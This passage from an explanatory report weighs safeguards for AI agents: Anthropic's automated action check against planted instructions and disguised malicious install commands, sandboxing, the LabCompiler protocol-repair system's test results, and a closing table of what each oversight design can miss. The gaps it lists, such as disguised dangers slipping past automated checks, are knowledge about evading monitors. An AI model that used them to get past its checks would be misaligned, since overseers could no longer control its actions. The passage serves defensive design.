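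Willison prefers a sandbox that limits which files and internet connections the agent can use. In August 2026, Willison also asked for more independent evidence that Anthropic's check stops planted instructions. One worry was an installation command that fetches a malicious package, because the command itself gives little sign of the danger.

The best reply is that people can measure an automated check much more thoroughly than they can measure a colleague, because they can run it on thousands of known dangers without fatigue affecting the results. But a new kind of attack could still get through, which is a reason to use the check inside a sandbox, where a missed attack does less damage.

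The check may also add to the work of people who review code later. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. Unless these customers add reviewers or make smaller changes, each pull request will get less attention.

### Repairing protocols before the work starts

For laboratory work, *LabCompiler* describes a system, presented in October 2026, that tries to turn imperfect protocols into steps that people and machines can check and carry out. It has three stages:

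1. An AI looks for faults, proposes the smallest repair it can, and compares the result with the original to make sure nothing else has changed. It keeps a record of its reasons and leaves a question for a person if the evidence doesn't settle what the author meant.
2. The system breaks the protocol into standard actions and records which material each one uses. For example, "add dye to every occupied well" becomes 17 separate transfers if there are 17 such wells.
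3. It assigns each group of actions to a suitable machine, if the laboratory has one, or to a person. It checks the machine's code against the limits of the equipment and, where possible, runs a simulation.

The researchers tested the repairs on 2,000 protocols that they had altered in four ways. They also used 259 protocols with real mistakes that student teams had made and experts had corrected in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. They measured how often the system named the right type of error, and gave each repair two points if it was complete, one if it was partly right and none if it failed. The table shows the average repair score on a scale from 0 to 100.

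| Type of error | Type named correctly | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing critical step | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 64.2% | 35.3 |
| Real mistakes by student teams | 76.8% | 55.5 |

Because partial repairs earn half marks, a repair score of 55.5 means that the system completely fixed between about 11% and 55.5% of the protocols. The system was very good at recognising that a step was missing but much worse at restoring it, so a scientist who sees that kind of warning should work out the missing step independently. The low score for ambiguous instructions may be partly unfair, because leaving a question for a person would probably count as a failed repair.

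These results come from a version that had learned from 400 other altered protocols. Without those lessons, it averaged only two percentage points higher on the altered protocols than the best general-purpose model at naming errors. The lessons raised its accuracy on the real mistakes from 54.4% to 76.8%, so they seem to help with more than the artificial errors.

Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. A laboratory would need one before relying on the system, since an unnecessary "repair" could ruin a good protocol. AI models scored the repairs, and experts checked a sample of the scores.

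The later stages were less reliable. The system assigned 74.7% of the groups of actions to the right machine or person. Its code passed the equipment checks for 63.3% of the groups meant for machines and scored 53.8 out of 100 for faithfulness to the intended experiment. The paper reports no laboratory experiments. A simulation can confirm that a robot is able to move a liquid, but the scientist still has to decide whether the liquid is the right one for the experiment.

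### What each design leaves to a person

| Design | Faults it can catch or limit | Faults it can miss | Decision left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Wrong results on the inputs tested | Faults on other inputs | What the program should do, and which cases matter |
| Comparison with a baseline | Unexpected changes from something that works | Faults the baseline shares | Which differences are intended |
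| Replication by a second team | Results that depend on one team's materials or technique | Mistakes in a protocol both teams follow | What to measure or control differently |
| Machine-checked proof | Any violation of the specification in the code it covers | Missing requirements, unproved code and faults in the checker | Whether the specification is complete |
| Sandbox and narrow permissions | Damage to anything the agent can't reach | Misuse of what it can reach | What the agent needs |
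| Reversible steps | Lasting damage to files and settings | Leaked data, injuries and used-up samples | Which actions need approval first |
| Staged release | Common faults, before they reach everyone | Rare, delayed or targeted harm | What to monitor, and when to stop |
| Automated action check | Many clearly dangerous or unauthorised actions | Disguised dangers and breaches of unstated limits | What the agent may do, and whether to allow high-stakes actions |
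| Automated protocol repair | Many missing steps, wrong values and contradictions | Faults it doesn't recognise or repairs wrongly | What ambiguous steps mean, and whether each repair is right |
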